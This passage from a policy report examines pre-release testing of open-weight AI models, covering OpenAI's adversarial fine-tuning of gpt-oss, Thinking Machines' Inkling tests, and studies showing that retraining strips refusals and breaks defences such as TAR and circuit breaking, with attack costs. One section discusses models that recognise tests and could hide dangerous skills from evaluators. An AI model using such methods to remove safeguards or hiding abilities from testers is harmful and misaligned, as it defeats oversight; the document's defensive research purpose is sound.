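OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The company also concluded that publishing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release the model, but neither their paper nor the model card gives a score that would have prevented the release. OpenAI describes the judgement as holistic, based on test results, likely attacks and available safeguards.

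Three outside reviewers examined the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. The substantial changes included creating TroubleshootingBench, whose questions were not available online, and adding the training data on faulty lab procedures.

METR (2025) made 17 of the 22 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It believes OpenAI carried out five of those six and part of the other, which was to have clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it set them.

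The missing criteria matter because the conclusion depended on a narrow margin. METR points out that o3 had already beaten the expert benchmarks on all but one of OpenAI's four biology tests, ProtocolQA. If OpenAI had counted three out of four as High, o3 would no longer have been a safe point of comparison for gpt-oss. TroubleshootingBench later partly supported OpenAI's view, since o3 also scored below the experts on that test.

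METR's review was also limited in scope. OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out in 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the approval process led to one material edit but did not change its conclusions.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines published the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three sets of tests.

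In its internal evaluations, the company tested how much the models knew about dangerous fields and how well they could apply that knowledge, how they responded to harmful requests, and how they handled text, images and audio in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including children and people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. Thinking Machines says the testers found no ability that would meaningfully raise risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also says that where the testers compared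 safeguards, Inkling's were not meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

In the fine-tuning study, the company retrained both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated its weapons and hacking tests. The retrained versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models, so the company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk.

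Outsiders have little information to check that conclusion against. In its account, Thinking Machines gives no scores and does not specify the comparison models, the attacker's budget or what result would have prevented release. It describes retraining the model to comply with harmful requests, but no further training in biology or hacking. OpenAI's results suggest this omission may matter less than it seems, since most of gpt-oss's gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But Thinking Machines does not say whether its retrained versions had a browser.

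The company also used a less demanding test than OpenAI did. It compared Inkling mainly with models people could already download, whereas OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss crossed a fixed danger threshold. Thinking Machines acknowledges that matching existing models is "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of adapting it, would make harmful abilities easier to use.

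### How rare such testing is

Even a sparse account like this one is unusual. Casper and colleagues, writing before Inkling came out, knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported an adversarial fine-tuning test before release.

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in a wider review from the research organisation RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that developers still rely on evaluation methods designed mainly for closed models, and that these methods miss risks specific to published weights. They propose four criteria for evaluating open-weight models and apply them to 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four criteria, and most met none.

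### Why the assumed attacker decides the result

Whether a model passes can depend on what kind of attacker the testers assume. gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's benchmarks when given 12 attempts at each professional hacking challenge, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would solve 75 percent of them with 367 attempts. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts unnoticed, but hundreds of failed break-ins on a live system would probably attract attention.

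Zhang proposes that developers describe the attacker in a standard form before they design a test. The profile has six attributes, each with four or five levels: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Money, for example, ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from under a day to more than six months.

Zhang's first example is a radicalised microbiology graduate student who works alone and has access to a university laboratory, several months to spare, less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. The student already knows the biology, so a test should measure whether the model helps people with similar training with planning and logistics. The second example is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, good software skills and a week at most. They know little about their target, so the test should measure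 how quickly the model helps them learn what they need. A quiz on biology or hacking facts would be a much better measure of the danger from the criminals than of the danger from the student.

On Zhang's scale, neither attacker has the skill to retrain a model's weights. A tester who followed either profile literally would therefore test only the released version of an open-weight model and miss versions retrained by other people, which both attackers could download. METR raises the related possibility that a biotechnology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then misuse. OpenAI's assumptions excluded this case. For published weights, the profile has to include the skills of anyone whose retrained models the attacker can download.

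Developers' policies are often too vague to support this kind of planning. Zhang examined 12 in April 2026. The start-up Magic described the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and four described no attacker for weapons or hacking. Most of the policies came from developers of closed models.

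The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point published a 2026 test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with an attacker at the opposite extreme from OpenAI's well-funded group. The testers asked each question once and did not follow up or try again after a refusal. They call their figures a lower bound. Such a test can show that a model helps even an attacker who makes little effort, but a good result provides almost no assurance about a determined one.

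### What a rule would have to specify

A law that only required an adversarial fine-tuning test would let the developer determine most of the result. The law would also need to specify at least five things about the test.

The rule would have to set an attacker budget for the tests, covering computing power, skill, data, time and number of attempts. Money alone is a poor measure. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of retraining steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows how much the need for suitable data would hinder an attacker. Assembling some of OpenAI's biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. The budget should also depend on the model. RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* explains that EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate to their aims, which would make it hard to justify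 a million-dollar test for every small model.

Testers need the weights, permission to retrain them and the tools an attacker would have. "Outside testing" can involve much less access than this. METR reviewed a draft paper, a description of the training data and transcripts from a retrained o4-mini, but did not retrain gpt-oss. Thinking Machines says its four testers had early access to Inkling, but does not say whether they could change the weights.

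A rule that allows comparison with existing models must specify which models, as of what date, and whether testers must retrain them too. The date mattered for gpt-oss. SecureBio found that the retrained model generally did better than R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and the company cited them as evidence that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what was available. A few weeks' delay can therefore make the same model look less risky.

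Whether a retrained model passes a test can depend on which human benchmark it is compared with. On the multiple-choice biology test, the retrained gpt-oss beat the 63 percent benchmark for a strong individual expert but not the 80 percent benchmark for the experts' most common answers. A developer that chooses between them after seeing the score can pass a model that it might otherwise have held back. METR prefers that developers publish fixed thresholds in advance. If the thresholds need updating as tests change, METR suggests that developers share the new ones with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

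Developers usually have the best tools for retraining their own models, but they also have an interest in releasing them. Governments have not taken over the testing, and the US review apparently leaves out open-weight models, as MacCarthy reported in Tech Policy Press. Zhang suggests that developers file a description of the attacker before the results are known, and that an independent body keep these descriptions in a public registry and check whether each test matched its description. Reporting requirements would help outsiders judge the scores. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the number of test questions, the date, and whether a person or another AI model graded the answers. A rule could also have the developer retrain the model under supervision while an outside body chooses the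 questions and scores the answers.

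## What can a pre-release test miss?

A pre-release test shows only what its testers could get out of a model with the methods they used at the time. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling found no unacceptable danger after retraining, but an attacker with better data, or with tools that appear a year later, could get a different result from the same weights.

### Lower and upper bounds on capability

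Suppose testers retrain a model in ten ways and the best version solves 40 percent of a set of dangerous tasks. This shows that the weights can support a score of at least 40 percent, which is a lower bound. To establish an upper bound, a score that no attacker could exceed, the testers would have to rule out every method they did not try. They could not do this even for prompts. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible prompts of just 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe.

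An upper bound also makes sense only for an attacker with limited resources. Someone with enough data and computing power could keep training a published model until little of the original remained. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes later training that makes a model do reliably what it could already do some of the time (elicitation) from later training that extends what it can do at all (creation). A higher score after retraining doesn't show which happened. The difference matters for forecasting because the weights limit what elicitation can bring out, whereas creation depends on what the attacker adds.

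Strictly speaking, simulated attacks on the weights raise the lower bound on what an attacker could extract, though Tse and colleagues write that they give "tighter upper bounds". If a retrained model stays under a danger threshold, the developer knows that its own team did not push it over, and has to argue separately that others would not either.

### How well one attack predicts another

That argument would be easier to make if the result of one attack predicted the results of others. Che and colleagues tested this on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, after training meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They ran 11 attacks on each version, five that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal calculations. They measured how much each attack raised the score on a biology test. Three underlying factors explained 89 percent of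 the variation in the attacks' success, which suggests that different attacks exploit related weaknesses.

The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It did the same on 60 of them against prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the team. A fine-tuning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of the danger from prompts, including some that testers have not seen. It does not give a cautious estimate of the danger from other fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning attacks in this study differed considerably from one another. All 65 versions came from one small model, so larger or newer models may behave differently.

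In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) compared nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They scored each altered model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. One variety of fine-tuning did the most damage on 14 models, but not on the other seven. The most damaging attack averaged 0.84, only slightly above two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82 and 0.81. A tester who used only one of these three attacks would usually come close to the worst case the study found, but would sometimes miss it.

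### Untried modifications

Most research on altered models uses fine-tuning, but people can change a model in many other ways. Casper and colleagues list pruning, which deletes some of the weights, merging two models, and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Each can weaken a model's safeguards. No existing set of tests covers the full range of changes, and testing every combination would cost too much.

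Attackers can also leave the weights alone and improve the scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, divides its work into steps and decides when to try again. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied how far an attacker could improve a hacking system without help from a stronger model or outside information. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and tried five methods:

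- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps in each attempt
- having the model revise its own prompt after a failure
- training it on its own successful solutions
- having it redesign its own workflow

Eight hours of computing on a single data-centre chip raised the system's score on a set of hacking challenges to more than 40 percent above its starting point. The challenges came from a competition for high-school students, so the gain is little evidence of how well the system could attack well-defended networks. But it took little computing, and developers had not tested for most of it. Wei and colleagues compared their methods with the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported for three earlier model releases, and with a government test of OpenAI's o1. All of these tests allowed repeated attempts, but none included the last three methods on the list.

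A test can also miss abilities if it gives the model too little computing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines a model's onset point as the smallest computing budget at which it solves more than 5 percent of a set of tasks. A test that stops below this point would show almost no ability in a model that an attacker could make useful by letting it run longer.

### Training settings and data

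Two teams can use the same kind of attack and get different results because fine-tuning involves many choices, such as how strongly each example changes the weights, how long training lasts and what the examples contain. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each pair of model and attack. They counted only altered models that kept at least 90 percent of their original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

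Without that condition, the most "harmful" version of Qwen3-8B saw its score on the general test fall from 59 percent to 18 percent. It answered dangerous questions but had lost much of its ability to answer them well.

A weak attack can be as misleading as clumsy retraining. Hossain and colleagues tested one defence on Qwen3-8B. After a short round of fine-tuning in which only 2 percent of the data was harmful, the model's harmfulness score stayed at 0.07. After full-strength fine-tuning, it was at least 0.82. A developer could truthfully say, based on the first result, that the model had passed a fine-tuning test.

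The choice of measure also affects what a test can miss. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that removing refusals by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of a model's answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while editing the weights directly to suppress refusals had almost no such effect. Multiple-choice scores did not reveal this loss of quality, so a tester who relied on them could test a degraded model without realizing that an attacker might have a more capable one.

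Attackers may also have better data than the testers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this possible weakness in their test of gpt-oss. They write that many harmful abilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and that further training on large amounts of text might improve them more than the reinforcement learning used in the test. Such text could include the biology documents that OpenAI removed before training gpt-oss.

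A much larger study of ordinary abilities, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), supports this concern. It compared models fresh from their initial training on text with models that had received further training. The fresh models were already close to the best scores that further training achieved on tests that rely heavily on knowledge, but they were far behind on maths and following instructions. If dangerous biology follows the same pattern, the kind of retraining that most testers use would reveal hidden reasoning ability but add little knowledge. Testers would then learn little about what a model could do for an attacker who owned a large specialist library and could afford to train the model on it.

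### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could hide a dangerous skill from testers and later use it for someone else. According to Tse and colleagues, the most advanced models increasingly tell the two apart and also exploit loopholes in tests.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports on 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model some prompts that resembled a test and others that resembled normal use, then checked whether a simple statistical classifier could identify the kind of prompt from the model's internal activity. The classifier worked better on larger models, and the improvement followed a regular curve.

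This is evidence that larger models represent the difference internally, but the study did not measure whether any model acted on it by hiding an ability. The study also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the main analysis because their results were anomalous and did not rise with size, so the trend is less general than the title suggests.

Retraining with reinforcement learning should give testers some protection against a model that deliberately fails, but only if the model sometimes tries. The training rewards correct answers, so it should gradually reduce deliberate failure. If the model never attempts a task, there are no correct answers to reward, and its score looks the same as that of a model without the skill.

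### A wider safety gap in larger models

Testing only the version that a developer plans to publish becomes more misleading as models grow. Dombrowski and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They measured it in Meta's Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

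Researchers estimated dangerous ability by multiplying the share of questions a model answered correctly on a test of weapons-related knowledge by the share of openly dangerous requests it agreed to answer. In biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest to about 85 percent for the largest. Removing the models' safeguards hardly changed their accuracy, but it raised the share of dangerous requests they agreed to answer from typically under 5 percent to as much as 95 percent.

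The gap widens because refusals hide more knowledge in larger models. At 5 percent compliance, the product is about 0.03 for the smallest model and 0.04 for the largest, so safeguarded models look almost equally safe at every size. At 95 percent compliance, it is about 0.52 for the smallest and 0.81 for the largest.

Dangerous ability after stripping increased with size in both families, though less neatly than in this example. Two families are too few to establish a general rule. The knowledge questions were harmless, so the product may overstate how well a model would answer a dangerous request. The models also had only ordinary safeguards, so the finding may not apply to a model whose developer kept dangerous knowledge out of training.

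### How test results age

The weights stay the same after publication, but the methods for using them improve. Let C(t) be the highest score that an attacker with a given budget can get from the weights at time t. Attackers can keep using old methods when new ones appear, and computing tends to get cheaper, so C(t) can rise but should not fall. If T is the best score that testers found before release, then:

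T ≤ C(release) ≤ C(later)

The first gap comes from incomplete testing, and more thorough work could narrow it. The second gap develops after release as new methods appear, so even a perfect test at release could not measure it.

Few researchers have measured how pre-release test results age on dangerous tasks. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports results on hazardous chemistry tasks for retrained versions of one published model, Llama 3.3 70B. The retrained versions at first closed about 39 percent of the gap to a stronger model, and this rose to about 71 percent as newer frontier models appeared.

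Evidence on ordinary tasks is broader but more mixed. Zhang and colleagues used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested about 2,400 more open-weight models, released up to March 2026. For each amount of computing used in initial training, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceeded. On four of six tests, this score barely changed between periods. In maths it kept rising, mostly among models that had used the most computing. The study groups models by computing rather than following the same weights over time, so better initial training could explain part of the rise. Even so, the results suggest that a test of knowledge may stay accurate for longer than a test of reasoning.

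Better scaffolding can also raise a model's score without changing its weights. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) reports experiments where stronger models wrote scaffolding for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Scaffolding that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22, and the stronger models' scaffolding also produced large gains. However, the best scaffolding partly exploited regularities in the test questions, so the gains may not carry over to messier work such as planning an attack.

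Newer models may gain less from added scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that hand-designed scaffolding helped strong coding agents little and often made them perform worse. It suggests that training had already taught these agents to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop. If so, test results for a strong agent with simple tools may stay accurate for longer than results for an older chatbot. But the paper also suggests that more training of this kind could raise scores further, and anyone with a model's weights can attempt that.

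Pre-release test results can also become outdated because of retrieval, in which a model searches for documents and uses them in its answers. As search tools improve, a model without dangerous knowledge can more easily find the text it would need. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of how much a large model's lack of expertise would limit it when it searches for information itself.

Developers have said little about how they account for improvements made to a model after training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for more detail on this from one developer. Under its policy, the developer tests with the tools and scaffolding in the "current ecosystem" and considers whether automated AI research might allow further enhancements. The policy does not specify how much future improvement to assume. For an open-weight model, that assumption would have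 to cover improvements made for as long as people keep using copies of it.

### Remedies before and after publication

A developer can leave a safety margin between a model's test score and the level it considers dangerous. This is the only common remedy that allows for methods nobody has invented yet. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend more cautious triggers for open-weight models, because the developer can't add controls after release. The evidence on ageing suggests that one margin would not suit every ability, since maths scores have risen much faster than scores on knowledge tests. The margin has to affect the decision to publish, because lowering the danger threshold afterwards doesn't change the copies already downloaded.

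Testing by several independent teams can leave fewer methods untried. In the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiments, scaffolds from different builders fixed different mistakes, and together they covered 97 percent of the weaker model's original errors, more than any single scaffold did. Che and colleagues found that combining different types of attack improved their predictions of the worst prompt attack. The benefit depends on the teams working differently, because five teams with the same public toolkit may all miss the same thing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers do not yet know which attacks are essential and which are redundant, so rule-makers have little basis for deciding how many teams are enough.

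The full access that Tse and colleagues recommend for auditors would also let them look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. Auditors need this access before publication if their findings are to influence the decision to publish. After publication, every researcher has the same access, and one of them may well discover something the auditors missed, but attackers can use that discovery too.

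Retesting keeps a result from going out of date before release. Tse and colleagues would require it not only when the form of release changes but also after any material change to a model's:

- training data
- later training methods
- architecture
- use of tools or ability to act as an agent

These triggers would catch a developer that tested an early version and published a stronger one. But they mostly concern changes the developer makes, so a new fine-tuning method or a fall in computing prices can make a published model more dangerous without setting off any of them. To catch that, a rule would need a fixed retesting schedule or a trigger tied to advances elsewhere.

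Regular retesting need not cover every published model. Zhang and colleagues found that a carefully chosen sample could reproduce their estimated ceilings at about 20 percent of the full testing cost, and at 5 percent for some tests. A public body could use such a sample to detect when older models become more capable than their release tests indicated, though it would first need similar data on dangerous tasks.

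The developer could then hold back a planned successor, and download platforms could remove the model and its known variants. Tse and colleagues say that if a published model turns out to belong in the most dangerous category, the response has to shift to protections in the wider ecosystem, such as stronger cyber defences and mandatory checks by companies that make DNA to order. These can reduce the harm from copies that nobody can recall, but they take time to put in place, and attackers can use the model in the meantime.

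## Can safeguards survive deliberate retraining?

A safeguard in published weights has to hold against people who can change those weights, without further help from the developer. Researchers have tried to make safeguards last by training a model so that later training has little effect, by removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model (unlearning), and by filtering hazardous material out of the training data. Filtering has lasted much longer than the other two in tests, but the evidence comes from small models and covers knowledge rather than behaviour. Filtering also fails when someone gives the model the missing information.

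These experiments use the same kind of retraining as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, but they measure how much retraining a safeguard withstands rather than how dangerous the model becomes. The usual unit is the training step, which is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a model that already has the unwanted knowledge. The developer collects text on the hazardous topic and on other subjects, then trains the model until it does badly on the hazardous text and about as well as before on the rest. Some methods push the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random noise. Another, circuit breaking, redirects that activity away from the patterns the same text used to produce.

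Retraining can restore much of the knowledge that a safeguard suppresses. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test that uses harmless questions as a proxy for knowledge about weapons, and on which guessing scores 25 percent. One unlearning method cut the model's biology score from 70.5 to 31.2 percent, but the score averaged 57.7 percent after retraining.

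Even retraining on harmless text can bring back a model's knowledge of biological threats. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working when they trained a model on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. This text is unlikely to have taught the model about those threats, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights and circuit breaking had only made it harder to reach.

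Developers of safeguards against retraining often report that their defences withstand thousands of retraining steps or more. According to Casper and colleagues, other researchers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred steps at best.

### TAR's claims in 2024

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make unlearning last. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), first applies an ordinary unlearning safeguard and then trains the model against simulated attackers. In each round, the developer copies the current model, retrains the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps and measures what it has relearned. They then adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The biology version went through 750 rounds.

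The training looks for weights θ that minimise this sum:

4 · E[R(attack(θ))] + K(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E averages over the attacks tried. R is a penalty that falls as the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text become less certain. K penalizes the model for getting worse at harmless text or processing it differently from before. The factor of 4 gives R more weight than K.

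The choice of R affected how long the safeguard lasted. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. Models trained that way produced huge errors in the attacker's first few steps, but then the safeguard failed. Rewarding uncertainty instead held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues then ran 28 retraining attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The TAR model scored 24.0 percent on the biology questions before the attacks and 31.3 percent on average afterwards, compared with 57.7 percent for the unlearning method. They concluded that attackers could not remove the safeguard "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning".

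The 2024 paper also reported that the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 67.3 to 54.9 percent, and that TAR failed against the two attacks that used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. In the conference version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) changed "thousands of steps" to "hundreds of steps".

### The durability study

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, within the limits their inventors had set. They first repeated each original attack five times, changing only the random order of the training examples.

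Rerunning the attacks was enough to break both defences, TAR and RepNoise. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks on TAR failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45 percent. In the repeat runs, each attack's best score was above 60 percent, close to that of the undefended model. RepNoise's inventors had switched off random ordering, so their attack ran the same way every time. With it switched on, the worst of five runs often left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

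The original results fell within the range of the repeat runs, so they were accurate, but an attacker can repeat the attack and keep the best result. Small changes to the training schedule or the software made the attacks succeed more consistently. Qi and colleagues traced part of TAR's apparent strength to unstable training in an attacker's first few steps, which makes retraining harder but leaves the knowledge in the model.

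They also found side effects that the original tests missed. An updated TAR model's score on school-level maths problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it complied with harmful requests on other subjects more often than the original model did. The study covered only two defences, but they were among the few whose inventors had clearly stated what their defence should withstand.

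### Later tests of refusal defences

Newer defences have done little better. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 of them and tested six on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some defences try to stop harmful training from working, while others let it work but try to make the model useless for everything else in the process.

The attack was ordinary fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps. All 72 runs on defended models made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the strongest attack on Llama-3.1-8B, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

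The one partial exception was a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on Zephyr, an open-weight chat model. But the defended model scored 0.425 on tests of ordinary ability, against 0.664 without the defence. On Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, harmfulness rose despite VAA, but the attacked model also lost much of its ordinary ability, which would have made it less useful to the attacker. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once and cannot say whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under longer training.

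They attribute the general failure to the developer having to act first. The developer chooses a defence before release, and each defence protects against a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated retraining. The attacker then decides how long to train and can go beyond that limit.

TamperBench, the 2026 study led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested more models and more kinds of attack. For each of the 21 models, Hossain and colleagues found at least one attack that raised harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale with little loss of general ability. Five of the models were versions of one Llama model with experimental defences, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes all 21 as among the most popular open-weight models.

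Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. With four of the defences, average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended level on two of the models. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two more defences destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability, yet the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

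Larger models have no obvious protection against retraining. In a smaller trial, retraining on 64 harmful examples raised the scores of Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B to 0.93. These results concern refusals, and Hossain and colleagues did not test models that had never learned the dangerous material.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained and tested several language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some learned from all of the text and others from a version without material related to biological threats.

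The full filter first searched every document for blocklisted terms and passed more than 90 percent of the documents without further review. A small AI classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document that contained at least two blocked terms, about 8 percent of the main training data.

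The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after training. Training on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

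O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this failure may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document can also read it without the model's help. This argument is more convincing for a single fact than for a project that requires combining many papers, where a novice would need the most help.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. In earlier studies, models trained on data with toxic text removed did not consistently resist retraining any better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because technical facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to produce abuse or comply with a harmful request. A filtered model could therefore lack knowledge about dangerous viruses but still write a threatening letter.

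The models in this experiment were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The tests were multiple-choice questions about facts and did not cover laboratory planning.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI had less encouraging results with a much larger model, gpt-oss. Halving the text from several biology datasets had no visible effect on the model, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

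The two results may not conflict, because the filters were different. O'Brien and colleagues removed almost everything that looked relevant and accepted the loss of many harmless documents. Removing only half of a dataset may not stop a model from learning a fact, because it may need to see the fact only a few times. OpenAI also reused an older filter for weapons-related material and has not published how much the filter removed.

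O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise similar models with and without the filter, so they could attribute the difference to filtering. OpenAI instead compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a separate model that may have differed in other ways. OpenAI's tests also relied more on solving problems, and a model can sometimes work out an answer that wasn't in its training data.

Size could also explain the difference, since larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents that a filter misses, but the available evidence suggests the opposite. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else. Even the largest of these models was much smaller than gpt-oss, which has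 117 billion parameters.

gpt-oss shows that a developer can filter its training data and still get no visible protection. *Deep Ignorance* shows that thorough filtering can work on a small model, but nobody has yet published a comparable experiment on a model near the current frontier.

### Removable modules

Filtering keeps the knowledge from everyone, including vaccine researchers. Some AI researchers are trying to put it in a separate part of the model instead, which the developer could keep for approved users and leave out of the published weights.

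Roland and colleagues add modules to a model at the start of training and direct what it learns from virology text, for instance, into a virology module. Removing the module should then remove the ability. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised computer code. After a module was removed, the models performed much like models trained on filtered data, and they resisted retraining better than models that had gone through unlearning.

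*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines knowledge of a subject to chosen weights. It works well even when some training documents are mislabelled, which would otherwise let some hazardous knowledge spread into the rest of the model. In one experiment, the researchers used it to remove biology learned from Wikipedia, and the model lost less of its other knowledge than it did with filtering. The method makes training somewhat less efficient.

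Both methods are attractive for open weights because a company could train one model and offer it in two forms. But they require a decision before training begins, and the larger tests used models of no more than 5 billion parameters. They also depend on the dangerous ability being separable from useful ones. Virology is a fairly distinct subject, but finding a software flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list such overlapping abilities as an open problem for filtering.

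### From training steps to hours and dollars

Ten thousand steps may not take much work. O'Brien and colleagues report that their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is 34 chip-hours in total, at about six seconds per step. The table assumes that an attacker can rent such a chip for $4 an hour and that time rises in proportion to the number of steps. A different rental price would change the costs proportionally.

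| Training steps resisted | Time on two chips | Computing cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 minutes | $1.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 hours | $14 |
| 10,000 | 17 hours | $136 |
| 100,000 | 7 days | $1,360 |

A model ten times larger would need roughly ten times as much computing per step, so 10,000 steps would cost about $1,400. The low end of the attacker's computing budget in OpenAI's gpt-oss test was $1 million, which would pay for more than 7,000 of the 17-hour attacks on the smaller model, or about 700 on the larger one.

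An attacker who can run 100 retraining steps already has the necessary chips, software and skill, so continuing to 10,000 takes little more than extra time. A tenfold improvement in resistance would be a major research result, but it might delay the attacker by only a day or a week.

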